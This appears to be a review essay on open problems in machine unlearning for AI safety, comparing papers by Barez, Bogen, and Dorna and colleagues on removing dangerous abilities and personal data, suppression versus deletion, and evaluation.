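In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez and colleagues argue that some targets are harder to unlearn than others. They consider identifiable training examples the easiest to remove, followed by general knowledge spread over many documents. Knowledge that is harmful only in some contexts is harder to remove, in their view, as are abilities that arise from combining several skills. They therefore see deleting personal data as the most viable use. They doubt that unlearning can reliably control dangerous abilities, because a model might rebuild them from harmless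 parts. It might, for example, work out a security exploit from basic programming concepts. Their examples are mostly hypothetical, and experiments that measured how often models rebuild removed abilities would strengthen the argument.

Barez and colleagues also warn that a model made to unlearn security vulnerabilities may fail to recognise and avoid them in new situations, a side effect that ordinary retain questions would not detect. They expect that developers will have to keep redefining the target as they discover new ways for harm to occur, so success on a fixed set of questions would only be a first step.

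Bogen and colleagues are more cautious about personal data. A request to delete someone's photographs might cover only portraits, or also family pictures and scenes where the person is in the background. A model retrained without a phone number may still produce that number, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. They also stress that no change to a model can control what people do with outputs that look harmless.

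Bogen and colleagues see a use for suppression. In 2019, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a request to remove search results about a person required Google to hide them from searches in EU countries, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data. By analogy, a filter might satisfy some requests about language models, but it wouldn't satisfy a law that required removal from the training data. Suppression alone is therefore a failure only if the request demands removal. Bogen and colleagues want judges and policymakers to set reasonable expectations for developers' best efforts, knowing that the results will be imperfect.

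Direct published replies from developers to either paper are hard to find, perhaps partly because some of the critics also develop unlearning methods. Among Bogen's co-authors, Eleni Triantafillou helped develop SCRUB and Nicolas Papernot helped develop the method of training on separate shards.

*OpenUnlearning*, by Dorna, Maini and colleagues, comes closest to a reply. They accept that evaluating unlearning may be as hard as achieving it, and propose that researchers improve methods and measures together on shared software. They are less interested in methods that detect sensitive prompts, because they think these become impractical as unlearning requests accumulate. Shilov and colleagues' work suggests addressing the doubts about dangerous abilities differently, by separating the knowledge during training.
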